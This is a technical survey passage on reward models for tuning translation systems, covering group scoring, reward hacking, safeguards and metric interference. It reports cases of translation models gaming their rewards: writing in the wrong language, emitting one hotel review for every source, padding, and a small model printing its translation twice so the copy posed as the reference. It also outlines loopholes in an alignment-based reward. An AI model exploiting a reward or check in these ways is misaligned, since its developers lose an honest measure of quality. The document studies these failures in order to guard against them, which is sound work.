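### Scoring the whole group together

GRPO uses only comparisons within a group of candidates, but most reward models score each candidate on its own. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the equal scores to this. A language model that reads one fluent translation at a time often gives it a perfect score, and a subtle mistake becomes obvious only next to a translation that doesn't contain it.

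The Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), released in February 2026, reads the source and all the candidate translations together. It writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. GRRM is based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and was trained on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples with two to four candidates each. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the candidates, so the training labels came from a model rather than people. After supervised training on Gemini's answers, reinforcement learning rewarded GRRM for the share of candidate pairs it ranked the same way as Gemini (better, worse or tied).

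Yang and colleagues tested the idea on five sets of translations with human ratings and on a set of difficult Chinese–English texts full of idioms and slang. The table shows the share of pairs ranked in the right order, with the average over the five rated sets in the middle column.

| | All six sets | Five sets with human ratings | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring singly | 56.2% | 57.2% | 51.3% |
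| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring jointly | 70.1% | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| CometKiwi, largest version | 60.2% | 62.8% | 46.7% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 62.1% | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| GRRM | 64.4% | 62.5% | 73.9% |

Joint scoring greatly improves Gemini's results on every set. Some of the gain must come from breaking ties, since two identical scores count as wrong unless the labels also tie. The evidence for GRRM is weaker than its average suggests. On translations that people rated, it was no better than CometKiwi or the Bradley–Terry model, which learned from the same Gemini labels. Its whole lead comes from the difficult texts, where each pair contains an expert human translation and a weak system's output, and the expert translation is assumed to be better.

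Yang and colleagues used GRPO to tune a version of Qwen2.5-7B that reasons before it translates, with about 150,000 examples in ten languages. The next table covers translation from English into seven languages other than Chinese. The last column is a quality score out of 100 from the language model gpt-oss-120b.

| Reward during tuning | BLEURT | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 57.1 | 65.7 |
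| Bradley–Terry model | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| CometKiwi (a smaller version) | 61.4 | 75.4 |
| BLEURT | 66.6 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 64.7 | 83.9 |

A sixth system, trained on scores from a language model that rated candidate translations one at a time, fell to 8.2 out of 100 because it often wrote in English regardless of the target language.

GRRM did best according to the judge, but BLEURT, an older metric that needs references, came close. The starting point also exaggerates the gain, because supervised training on reasoning used only Chinese–English data and seems to have harmed the other languages. A version that translated without reasoning scored 75.3 after supervised training, and GRRM raised it only to 78.9. Yang and colleagues report no human comparison of the tuned systems' output, so they can't rule out that the judge shares some of Gemini's preferences.

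Joint scoring with GRRM is slower than one pass through a metric such as CometKiwi because GRRM has to generate a written comparison. GRRM may also rank groups less accurately when they are much larger than those in its training. Yang and colleagues also warn that it can give a high score to the best of several bad translations. GRPO would have this problem with any scorer, since it subtracts the group's mean score and so discards the absolute level of the scores.

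### Rewarding a draft by its corrections

In *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the system samples eight drafts for each source and then eight corrected versions of each draft, 72 texts in all. CometKiwi and an overlap measure score the corrected versions, and each draft receives the average score of its eight corrections. GRPO treats the eight drafts as one group and each draft's corrections as a separate group.

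Comparing corrections of the same draft helps with credit assignment, because they share most of their wording. If one correction of draft C changes "broken" to "opened" and another doesn't, the gap between their scores depends largely on that word. Scores also vary less within a group of such corrections, which makes the group's average a more reliable baseline. Shen and colleagues therefore give the correction step eight times the weight of the drafting step. A correction that leaves a mediocre draft unchanged gets a reward of 0, and a text that exceeds the length limit gets −1.

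For English–Finnish, the team tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 7,000 sentence pairs, and its xCOMET score on WMT 2024 rose from 58.2 to 76.5. MT-R1-Zero, a GRPO method that samples only translations, reached 69.8 with the same number of samples. Gemini 3 Pro rated the new method's output better for 540 of 998 sentences and MT-R1-Zero's better for 310. For Chinese–English, where the tuned model was much smaller, the split was nearly even, at 459 to 453.

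These results come from the full procedure, in which the system also corrects its draft at test time, so it gets a second attempt that MT-R1-Zero doesn't. In a separate test on a smaller sample, the first drafts alone still scored higher than MT-R1-Zero's translations. That is somewhat surprising, because the reward for a draft depends on how good its corrections are, so a draft with an obvious, easily fixed error could earn as much as a perfect one.

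### GRPO without a large language model

Most translation studies with GRPO use language models with several billion parameters. In May 2026, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues applied it to two smaller versions of NLLB-200, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The system generated 12 candidate translations for each of about 1,000 English sentences. The reward was the average of the CometKiwi score and the LaBSE score, which measures how close the source and translation are in meaning. Training changed only a small set of added parameters and used about 4 GB of memory for the smaller model. A separate test of data size covered Basque and Traditional Chinese, and about 500 source sentences were enough for reliable gains in both.

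For the larger model, gains in overlap with references ranged from 0.1 to 5.0 points. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues treat Traditional Chinese as a special case. Without it, their statistics show a correlation of +0.67 between starting score and gain, so the languages that NLLB already handled well tended to gain more. This is the opposite of their conclusion that gains tend to be largest where the starting system is weakest. Traditional Chinese gained the most, but some of that gain may come from using the right script, because NLLB is known to confuse it with Simplified Chinese.

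In a small blind test, one bilingual speaker per sentence pair compared translations from the original and tuned systems, using about 50 sentences in each of four languages. For Traditional Chinese, the speakers preferred the tuned system's translation in 68% of cases and the original's in 8%. They had no significant preference for Bengali, Turkish or Polish, although overlap scores had risen by up to 2 points.

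Changing the strength of the KL penalty, or removing it, made little difference. The team attributes this to freezing most of the network, which already keeps the system close to its starting point. Clipping may also explain the result. In the paper's formula, the clipped ratio compares the tuned system with the frozen starting model, whereas GRPO normally compares it with the version that generated the samples. If the code matches the formula, clipping itself discourages large departures from the starting model.

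The smaller model's Tibetan translations improved by 3 points in the short training run, but in a longer run of 10,000 steps both models collapsed to almost no overlap with the references. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found that all the candidates were receiving similar rewards by then, and argue that dividing by a tiny standard deviation produced huge updates. This can't fully explain the collapse, because an advantage in a group of 12 can't exceed about 3.3, however small the deviation. The direction of the updates is a more likely cause. On graded Tibetan translations, CometKiwi's scores barely tracked quality (a correlation of 0.12, ignoring the sign), so half of the reward was close to noise. Saving the system at intervals and keeping the version that did best on separate sentences avoided the collapse.

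### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Parallel text and a QE model | Cheap, and compatible with every other method |
| Reranking | A metric and many candidates for every translation | Leaves the system unchanged and is easy to undo |
| Best of $k$ | Source texts and a reward model | Runs on ordinary supervised training code |
| DPO | Preference pairs and a frozen copy | No sampling, and a built-in tie to the starting system |
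| CPO | Preference pairs | One model in memory, with gains that human raters confirmed |
| KTO | Accept-or-reject labels and a frozen copy | Uses labels that form no pairs |
| REINFORCE | Source texts and a reward model | Simplest way to learn from new samples |
| PPO | The same, plus a value model | A separate advantage for every token |
| GRPO | Source texts, a reward model and several candidates per source | New samples without a value model |

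With a few thousand human judgements and no trustworthy reward model, the natural choice is CPO if the labels form pairs and KTO otherwise. Both methods stop being informative once the system no longer makes the mistakes in the data. GRPO can continue to improve the system because it scores the system's current translations, but its success depends on how well the reward model separates candidates of similar quality. For a language such as Tibetan, where CometKiwi can barely separate them, supervised training on even a small set of references may be safer. In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' comparison for the smaller NLLB model, three passes of supervised training raised COMET-22 for Tibetan by 0.068, while GRPO raised it by 0.004.

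## Bad translations that earn high rewards, and how to block them

For Tibetan, tuning went wrong because half of the reward was close to noise. Tuning can also go wrong when a reward model is accurate on most translations but gives high scores to one kind of bad translation. If the system ever produces that kind, training makes it more common, and the reward rises while the output gets worse.

### How a rare mistake spreads

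A reward model's human-labelled training data includes hardly any empty, copied or wrong-language translations, so its scores for them are extrapolations. The French translation D, for example, is fluent and has the right meaning, two properties that usually go with a high score in the training data.

Tuning produces far more translations than any test set contains. In *Mending the Holes*, one pass through the training data produces eight translations for each of 254,000 sentences, or about two million in total. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 translations would appear about 20 times.

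Suppose that seven of the eight candidates in a GRPO group get the same reward and the eighth, a bad translation, gets a higher one. Its advantage is then about 2.6, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get about −0.4. The update makes the bad translation more likely and the other seven less likely.

Training on the best of several samples has the same effect. If 0.1% of samples contain the mistake and the reward model always ranks it first, the best of eight contains it 0.8% of the time. If the system learned to reproduce the proportions in the selected samples exactly, the mistake would appear in 6% of them after the second round, 40% after the third and 98% after the fourth. Real updates are smaller, so the mistake spreads more slowly, but it still stays rare for a while and then quickly becomes common. A graph of the average reward would only show an improvement.

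### Overlong translations and the wrong language

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* documented this in 2024, when QE models were still new as rewards. One of its examples is a Chinese phrase about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE, an older QE model, gave these scores to three translations that should have been in English:

| Translation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2.84 |
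| Correct, followed by five invented rules for responsible drinking | 5.60 |
| In German | 4.58 |

The researchers used RAFT to train on the best of eight samples. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were uncommon in the early and middle rounds but surged later. With this reward model, quality fell while the reward rose in three of the four combinations of translation system and language group.

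The worst case was NLLB-200, tuned to translate between Ukrainian and English and between Ukrainian and Czech. The table gives averages over these four directions.

| | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning with the reward | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| RAFT | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| RAFT+, with rules against bad output | 79.3 | 65.9 |

The COMET score rose even though COMET compares each translation with a reference. Most of the rise came from Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET rose from 57.3 to 73.8 while BLEURT fell from 43.4 to 30.1. The researchers read the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET and COMET-QE share this weakness because the two models are so similar.

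RAFT+ rejects a candidate if the ratio of its length to the source's falls outside a set range, or if a language-identification program reports the wrong language. A rejected candidate gets a reward of minus infinity, so it can never be the best of the eight. Among A to D, the language rule would remove D. Neither rule would catch "freezer" in B, because B has the right length and is in English.

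The rules barely lower scores when they aren't needed. For LLaMA-2 on the same four directions, BLEURT was 69.6 without them and 69.5 with them. Professional translators judged LLaMA-2's output after RAFT+ to be at least as good as its output before reward tuning in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English cases. Because the baseline had no reward tuning, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. According to the paper, invented content of normal length passes both rules, and language identification is unreliable for very rare languages.

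### One translation for every source

Comparing each candidate with a reference doesn't prevent reward hacking either. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to tune translation systems on six metrics in turn. An English–German system tuned on BLEURT began to output the same hotel review for unrelated sentences. The review, in clumsy German, praises the hotel's location and staff twice each. BLEURT gave it 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a".

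The tuned system produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. For another 386, it produced a version that differed only in one capital letter. BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero.

The translation system produces the review partly because its training data contained many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable," so it could generate something similar fairly easily from any source. It is less clear why BLEURT overrates the review. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias, because some of it came from translation corpora and some was artificial.

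BARTScore rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. The German–English system tuned on it often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over, because repeated simple words are highly predictable. For another version of BARTScore, the team found endings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on English–German. One adds the ordinary supervised loss to the objective:

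$$L = \lambda L_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{NLL}}$$

Here $L_{\text{MRT}}$ is the loss based on the metric and $L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the cross-entropy on the reference. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6. Making a hotel review more likely then raises $L_{\text{NLL}}$, because it makes the references less likely. But this remedy needs a reference for every training sentence.

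The other remedy combines BLEURT with a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares word vectors. Both combinations stopped the collapse. The team measured the entropy of the output, which shows how varied the sentences are. The references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 different sentences. Tuning on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, while both combinations gave 11.55. High entropy doesn't show that the translations are correct, since a system that copied every source sentence would also score 11.55. Gains on other metrics are better evidence. With BLEURT and COMET together, UniTE, a metric outside the reward, improved by about 14.5%.

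### Checking the language and the coverage

Newer metrics have similar weaknesses. *Mending the Holes*, from March 2026, gives examples for xCOMET and MetricX-24, both used without references. One example uses an English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese. It says that Ring's chief executive started the company because he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage.

| Output | Penalty predicted by MetricX (0 to 25) |
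|---|---|
| Chinese, saying that Ring's main business was attracting customers with doorbells | 3.70 |
| Accurate, but in Japanese | 3.59 |
| English paraphrase of the source | 0.66 |

The English paraphrase receives a smaller penalty than one minor error. The examples don't include scores for correct translations, so they show that MetricX penalizes bad translations too lightly, but not that it scores them above correct ones. The tuning results are stronger evidence. After training with MetricX alone, LLaMAX, an open language model for about 100 languages, wrote 92% of its translations in the wrong language.

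A small model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to supply its own reference. MetricX and xCOMET can also take a reference translation, which comes after the candidate in the input. In every output, the small model wrote its translation, then a heading, then the same translation again, so the second copy took the place of the reference and matched perfectly. The artificial bad examples made for MetricX-24 included candidates printed twice, but the version with a heading was apparently different enough to escape the penalty.

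The remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks to the MetricX score:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ r_{\text{QE}}(x,y) + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The QE score $r_{\text{QE}}$ is the predicted penalty with its sign reversed, so it runs from −25 to 0. $F_1$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up. A multilingual model turns each word into a vector, and a pair counts as aligned if its similarity exceeds a small threshold in both directions. With $k$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, precision is $k/n$, recall is $k/m$, and

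$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

Omissions reduce the number of aligned pairs, and padding increases $n$.

A German word copied into the translation would align perfectly with itself, so "Store the angebrochene Flasche in the refrigerator" could score well and still pass as English. WALAR therefore uses a second program to find words from other languages in a translation and removes them before calculating the alignment.

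We assume that MetricX predicts the MQM penalties of A, B and C exactly but gives D a penalty of only 2.4, about what it gave a Korean translation in one of the paper's examples. The German source has 16 words. Matching them by hand to the words of each translation gives 12 pairs each for A, B and C, and 11 for D.

| | QE score | $F_1$ | QE score + 20 $F_1$ | WALAR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.80 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
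| B | −5 | 0.80 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| C | −7 | 0.83 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| D | −2.4 | 0.79 | 13.3 | −25 |

D ranks second on the QE score alone and stays second when the alignment score is added, because French words align with German ones as easily as English words do. Only the language check puts D last. The alignment score also does not distinguish "refrigerator" from "freezer", and it is slightly higher for C because C omits "the", which has no separate counterpart in the German.

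Alignment is more useful for detecting output of the wrong length. If the correct English translation stopped after "refrigerator", the alignment part of its reward would fall by 5.6 points, a little more than the MQM penalty for a major error. Adding "Shake well before use" would lower it by 1.9 points.

In GRPO, D's extreme reward again pushes the other candidates' advantages close together, to 0.77, 0.52 and 0.43 for A, B and C. RAFT+ avoids this because it drops rejected candidates.

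### Results on 1,414 language directions

The team tuned three language models with WALAR and tested them on translation from and into seven languages, each paired with about 100 others. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text in every language into word pieces the same way. The xCOMET scores cover only the languages xCOMET supports, and translations in the wrong language get the lowest possible score.

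| | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | xCOMET before | xCOMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3, 8 billion parameters | 17.3 | 19.5 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| TranslateGemma, 4 billion | 16.0 | 17.0 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.8 | 14.3 | 54.1 | 57.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash, which compared LLaMAX's translations with references, rated them 57 out of 100 on average before tuning and 67 after. The older and much smaller NLLB model, with 1.3 billion parameters, still scored well above the tuned LLaMAX on spBLEU, at 24.3, and about the same on xCOMET, at 71.2.

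Some of the gain comes from using the right language. The share of LLaMAX's translations into Swahili that were in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%, and the xCOMET score for Swahili rose from 53.7 to 62.2. If wrong-language output scored 0, the translations that were already in Swahili averaged about 64 before tuning, so they may not have improved by this measure. This estimate is rough because the share and the score cover different sets of source languages. For translation from English, the share in the right language rose only from 90% to 93%, while xCOMET rose from 68.7 to 76.4, so most of that gain must have another cause.

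The team also trained LLaMAX with parts of the reward left out. The scores here are for translation out of the seven languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
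| Human references | 0% | 62 | | |

Tuning with the language check but no alignment score gave the highest xCOMET but lowered spBLEU. The paper attributes the low spBLEU to padding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned system's translations were even longer on average and had a higher spBLEU. A few extremely long outputs may have inflated the untuned system's average, while the tuned system may have padded many translations a little.

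Native speakers compared LLaMAX's translations before and after tuning with the full reward. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the tuned version in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. This is good evidence that the full reward helps in these two pairs. The speakers didn't compare the tuned version with one trained using only the language check, so the evidence for the alignment score comes from spBLEU and output length.

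### How the alignment score could be exploited

A translation can earn a high alignment score by matching most words of the source while getting its meaning wrong. The other line from the medicine leaflet, correctly translated as "Do not take the tablets on an empty stomach", has seven aligned pairs and an $F_1$ of 0.78. The mistranslation "Take the tablets on an empty stomach" has six pairs and an $F_1$ of 0.75. It therefore loses only 0.6 points for reversing the advice, about half the penalty for a minor error, and the rest of the penalty has to come from MetricX.

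Word-for-word translation also has an advantage. "Finish it within 14 days" scores about half a point more than "use it up within 14 days", because "up" matches nothing in the German. Over many updates, this could push the system to follow the source wording too closely. Required words with no counterpart in the source, such as English articles in a translation from Russian, also lower the score. Omitting one might raise the score by half a point, so MetricX needs to penalise the grammar error by more than that.

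Repetition could be a more serious loophole. Under the paper's formula, one source word can align with several words in the translation. The program converts similarities into shares that add up to 1, so two copies of a word would each get about half, far above the 0.001 threshold. Printing the whole correct translation twice would then double the 12 pairs to 24 and raise $F_1$ from 0.80 to 1.09, a gain of nearly 6 points. MetricX might cancel that gain, and the tuned system's average length of 65 tokens rules out widespread doubling. Counting each word in at most one pair would close the loophole, if the code doesn't do so already.

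The weight of the alignment score matters too. As the team raised it from 0 to 20 in steps of 5, spBLEU on a validation set rose from 12.9 to 19.7 and xCOMET slipped from 73.6 to 72.5. At 25, spBLEU dropped to 16.7 and xCOMET to 71.1. Exploitation of the alignment score could cause a sudden drop like this, but so could an unstable training run. The team chose 20 for its high spBLEU, but spBLEU also counts matching words, so it can't detect overly literal translations.

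### Vague paraphrases and copied words

Reward hacking is harder to notice when the output is still in the right language and about the right length. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reason before translating. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only reward for translation quality, that reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source.

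Copied words are clearly a fault, but the fall in BLEU alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse. The paper isn't entirely consistent here, since the same graph's caption says that translation quality improved with every reward.

Ye and colleagues added BLEU to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + \text{BLEU} + \text{COMET} - \lambda\, r_{\text{rep}}$$

BLEU and COMET each run from 0 to 1. The format reward is 1 if the output has separate sections for the reasoning and the translation. Otherwise it is −1, and a fixed −2 replaces the two quality scores. The last term penalises repeated sequences of 20 tokens, but only in the reasoning, so it does not discourage padding in the translation. With the mixed reward, BLEU and COMET rose together in both the 7-billion- and the 14-billion-parameter models. This confirms that training no longer raised one score at the expense of the other,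 but it is weak evidence of better translations because both scores were part of the reward.

BLEU limits vague paraphrasing at the expense of good paraphrases. Take "Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator and use it up within 14 days" as the reference:

| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| B, with "freezer" for "refrigerator" | 0.80 |
| Keep the bottle in the fridge once opened and finish it within 14 days. | 0.27 |

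COMET would have to score the correct paraphrase more than 0.53 higher than B to reverse this order, which is very unlikely for two fluent sentences that differ so little in meaning. Giving BLEU a smaller weight would reduce the problem but also weaken the protection.

The model's reasoning could also degenerate into stock sentences. When the model had no initial supervised training on examples of reasoning, three such sentences made up about 73% of its reasoning for Chinese–English. The most common began "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English by identifying the key phrases". A stock sentence earns the format reward just as real analysis does, much as the hotel review earned a high score from BLEURT.

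### Retraining the reward model on new output

All the remedies so far keep the reward model fixed. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that even a nearly perfect test result can become irrelevant during tuning. They worked on subtitles from Chinese videos and paired a stronger translation of each text, by GPT-4o, with a weaker one by Qwen2.5-7B, the system they wanted to improve. A reward model trained on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss picked the stronger translation 99.5% of the time.

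As Qwen was tuned against this reward model, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings improved at first and then got worse, and the system started adding content that was not in the source. The reward model had learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the untuned Qwen, which was easy because the two differed consistently, though not necessarily in errors. Once tuning had changed Qwen's style, this distinction became a poor guide to quality, and the training pairs contained few examples of the new mistakes.

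Li and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model in every round:

1. The current translation system translates the source texts again.
2. Software removes pairs in which the new translation is already very similar to the stronger one.
3. The reward model trains on the remaining pairs, along with some of the system's translations from earlier rounds.
4. GRPO tunes the translation system against the updated reward model.

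If the system has started to invent content, human annotators now label the translations that contain it as worse. Keeping some older translations in the data should stop the reward model from forgetting earlier mistakes.

Retraining alone didn't solve the problem. On the subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 3.13 before tuning to 3.68 after the second round, then fell to 3.53 after the third. CometKiwi still rose slightly in the third round, so it gave no warning. Li and colleagues then gave the reward model a second output, trained to predict BLEU. It can estimate word overlap for new candidates without a reference. They tested it on English–Chinese texts from WMT:

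| | BLEU, retraining only | CometKiwi | BLEU, with predicted BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 31.5 | 65.4 | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| Round 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| Round 2 | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
| Round 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

Without the second output, BLEU fell below its starting value while CometKiwi kept rising, as Ye and colleagues also found. With it, both scores rose in every round. Supervised fine-tuning reached 38.8 on BLEU and 71.4 on CometKiwi, and the full method ended only slightly higher.

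The method also always labels the stronger translator's version as better. This is reasonable at first, but more of these labels will be wrong as the tuned system improves, and the reward model may go back to learning differences in style. For the subtitles, GPT-4o both wrote the stronger translations and rated the results, so its ratings may partly measure how much the system sounds like GPT-4o.

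### What each safeguard catches, misses and costs

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for language and length | Known failures that software can measure | Fluent text with the wrong meaning | Very little |
| Several metrics together | Failures that only one metric overrates | Weaknesses that the metrics share | Extra scoring, and sometimes references |
| Distance penalty | Text the starting system almost never writes | Faults it already has | Slower improvement, and usually a second model in memory |
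| Early stopping | Quality that rises and then falls | Damage before the best point | A separate test at intervals |
| Retraining the reward model | Failures that appear during tuning | Faults also present in the better translations | New pairs and more training every round |
| Fresh human labels | Anything a careful reader notices | Rare failures in a small sample | Paid work in every language |

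Combining metrics works best if they fail on different texts. BLEURT overrated the hotel review, but COMET didn't. In the Czech–Ukrainian experiment, COMET gave high scores to wrong-language output, and BLEURT scores revealed the problem. Adding COMET to COMET-QE would probably have helped little there. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the two halves of their reward, LaBSE and CometKiwi, across 5,060 translations, so each added information. But a copied source sentence gets a perfect LaBSE score of 1, so averaging the two won't prevent copying if CometKiwi also rates the copy highly.

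The distance penalty (the KL term that ties the system to its starting point) works best against text that the starting system is very unlikely to produce. If training reached the exact optimum and all other translations had equal rewards, a mistake with a starting probability of one in a billion would make up half of the output only if its reward exceeded theirs by about $21\beta$. For a mistake that already occurs in 1% of outputs, $4.6\beta$ would be enough. LLaMAX wrote 7.7% of its translations in the wrong language before tuning, and this share rose to 92% in the run with MetricX alone, despite a penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

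Ye and colleagues varied the penalty's strength between 0 and 0.05, and their average quality score stayed between 64.4 and 64.9. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues had also found little difference. These results suggest that a weak penalty does little harm. They are weaker evidence on whether the penalty prevents collapse, because both studies also combined two quality measures in the reward, and neither reported a collapse at any of these settings.

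Early stopping needs a measure that isn't part of the reward. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each system that scored highest on the metric they were optimising. For BLEURT, that version wrote hotel reviews. It reached its peak score after 5,750 update steps, while the system tuned on COMET peaked after 550. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, quality rose and then fell in two of the four combinations, so stopping at the right time would have kept some of the gain. For NLLB on the Ukrainian data, BLEURT fell from the start, so early stopping could only have returned the original system, and a developer monitoring COMET would have continued training.

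Fresh human labels are the only safeguard here that doesn't rely on another program's judgement or on someone having foreseen the fault. Error span annotation typically takes 34 seconds per segment, so one person can rate 200 translations in just under two hours. If 1% of the output has a certain fault, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one example, but if only 0.1% has it, the chance is 18%. Rating 100 segments in each of the 1,414 directions tested in *Mending the Holes* would take more than 1,300 hours for a single check, and annotators for some of the languages would be hard to find.

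People can find such faults with less reading if they focus on the translations with the highest rewards, where a fault that the reward model overrates should be concentrated. If 0.1% of all translations have the fault and all of these are in the top 1% by reward, then one in ten of the top 1% has it, and reading 50 of them should reveal about five cases. The developer can then write a rule against the fault or use the labelled examples to retrain the reward model. Random samples are still necessary because some faults may be in translations with ordinary rewards.

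## Checking whether the tuned translations are better

Reading the highest-scoring translations can reveal a fault in the reward model. But tuning favours translations partly because the reward model overrates them, so deciding whether the system improved overall takes a separate evaluation. Suppose a score is the sum of a translation's true quality and an unrelated error, both with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 candidates then raises the score by 2.64 points on average. Half of that gain comes from error in the chosen candidate's favour rather than better quality.

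A second metric corrects this only if its errors differ. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second metric would show a gain of 1.98 points, which is still 0.66 too high. Shared errors are likely because most neural metrics learn from similar WMT labels and have similar designs. For example, if those labels include few medicine leaflets, two metrics could give "freezer" nearly the same score as "refrigerator".

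### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation. Interference is direct if a metric chooses among candidates while the system translates, as in reranking, and indirect if it affects the system's parameters through training data or rewards.

To study indirect interference, they trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They drew the examples at random in one run and selected them with a reference-free metric in three others. The table gives results for English–Chinese.

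| Who chose the examples | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

Filtering beats random selection on all four measures. But on each neural metric, the system trained on that metric's own selection scores best, so these three metrics can't show which filter is best.

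In the test of direct interference, Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, generated 20 candidates per source, and MBR decoding chose among them. Compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6.

Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET and chrF on single translations. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one and used no metric to choose the output, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sources. When they used COMET to choose the output, the metrics agreed for about 63% of sources, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Without interference, a gain of that size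 would normally mean that people prefer the new system 95% of the time.

Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. The two metrics had a correlation of 0.75 on single translations, the same as in the opening example for metrics whose errors are half shared. The correlation alone doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from shared errors and how much from shared accuracy, but it does show that BLEURT is a poor independent check on COMET.

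Language-model judges have the same problem. For Chinese–English, choosing candidates with Prometheus 2 raised the average score from that judge from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET had no part in choosing. It replaces the affected system's COMET scores with these predictions. On WMT 2024 data, its soft pairwise accuracy was 82.78%, against 82.77% for uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, the figures were 68.5% and 67.8%. Another version reached 86.6%, but they found it by comparing many combinations on the same data. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX would not have helped either, since both scored about 82%.

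### When people rate the metric's choices

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, checked such gains against human judgement. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 128 candidates per source in 14 language pairs, and each of 14 general metrics picked its favourites. These are the average scores when MetricX-QE did the choosing:

| | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
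|---|---|---|
| MetricX penalty | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| xCOMET, largest version | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi, largest version | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

Human raters judged MetricX-QE's choices worse than the greedy translations, but a developer who checked those choices only with xCOMET and CometKiwi would have concluded that quality had improved. COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF scores fell, so a developer using a wider set of metrics would have had some warning in this case.

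Raters marked MQM errors in translations of 400 sources in each of six language pairs, with the same rater judging every translation of a given source. Choosing candidates with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, and was significantly worse in four cases. The best results came from ranking the candidates separately under several metrics, both neural and overlap-based, and taking the candidate with the best average rank. Translations chosen this way had significantly lower error penalties than those from greedy decoding.

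In one Chinese source text, a seller tells a customer that an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET both picked a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave that translation 11 penalty points and the greedy translation 1. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one, which shows how an ensemble of metrics can avoid this kind of error.

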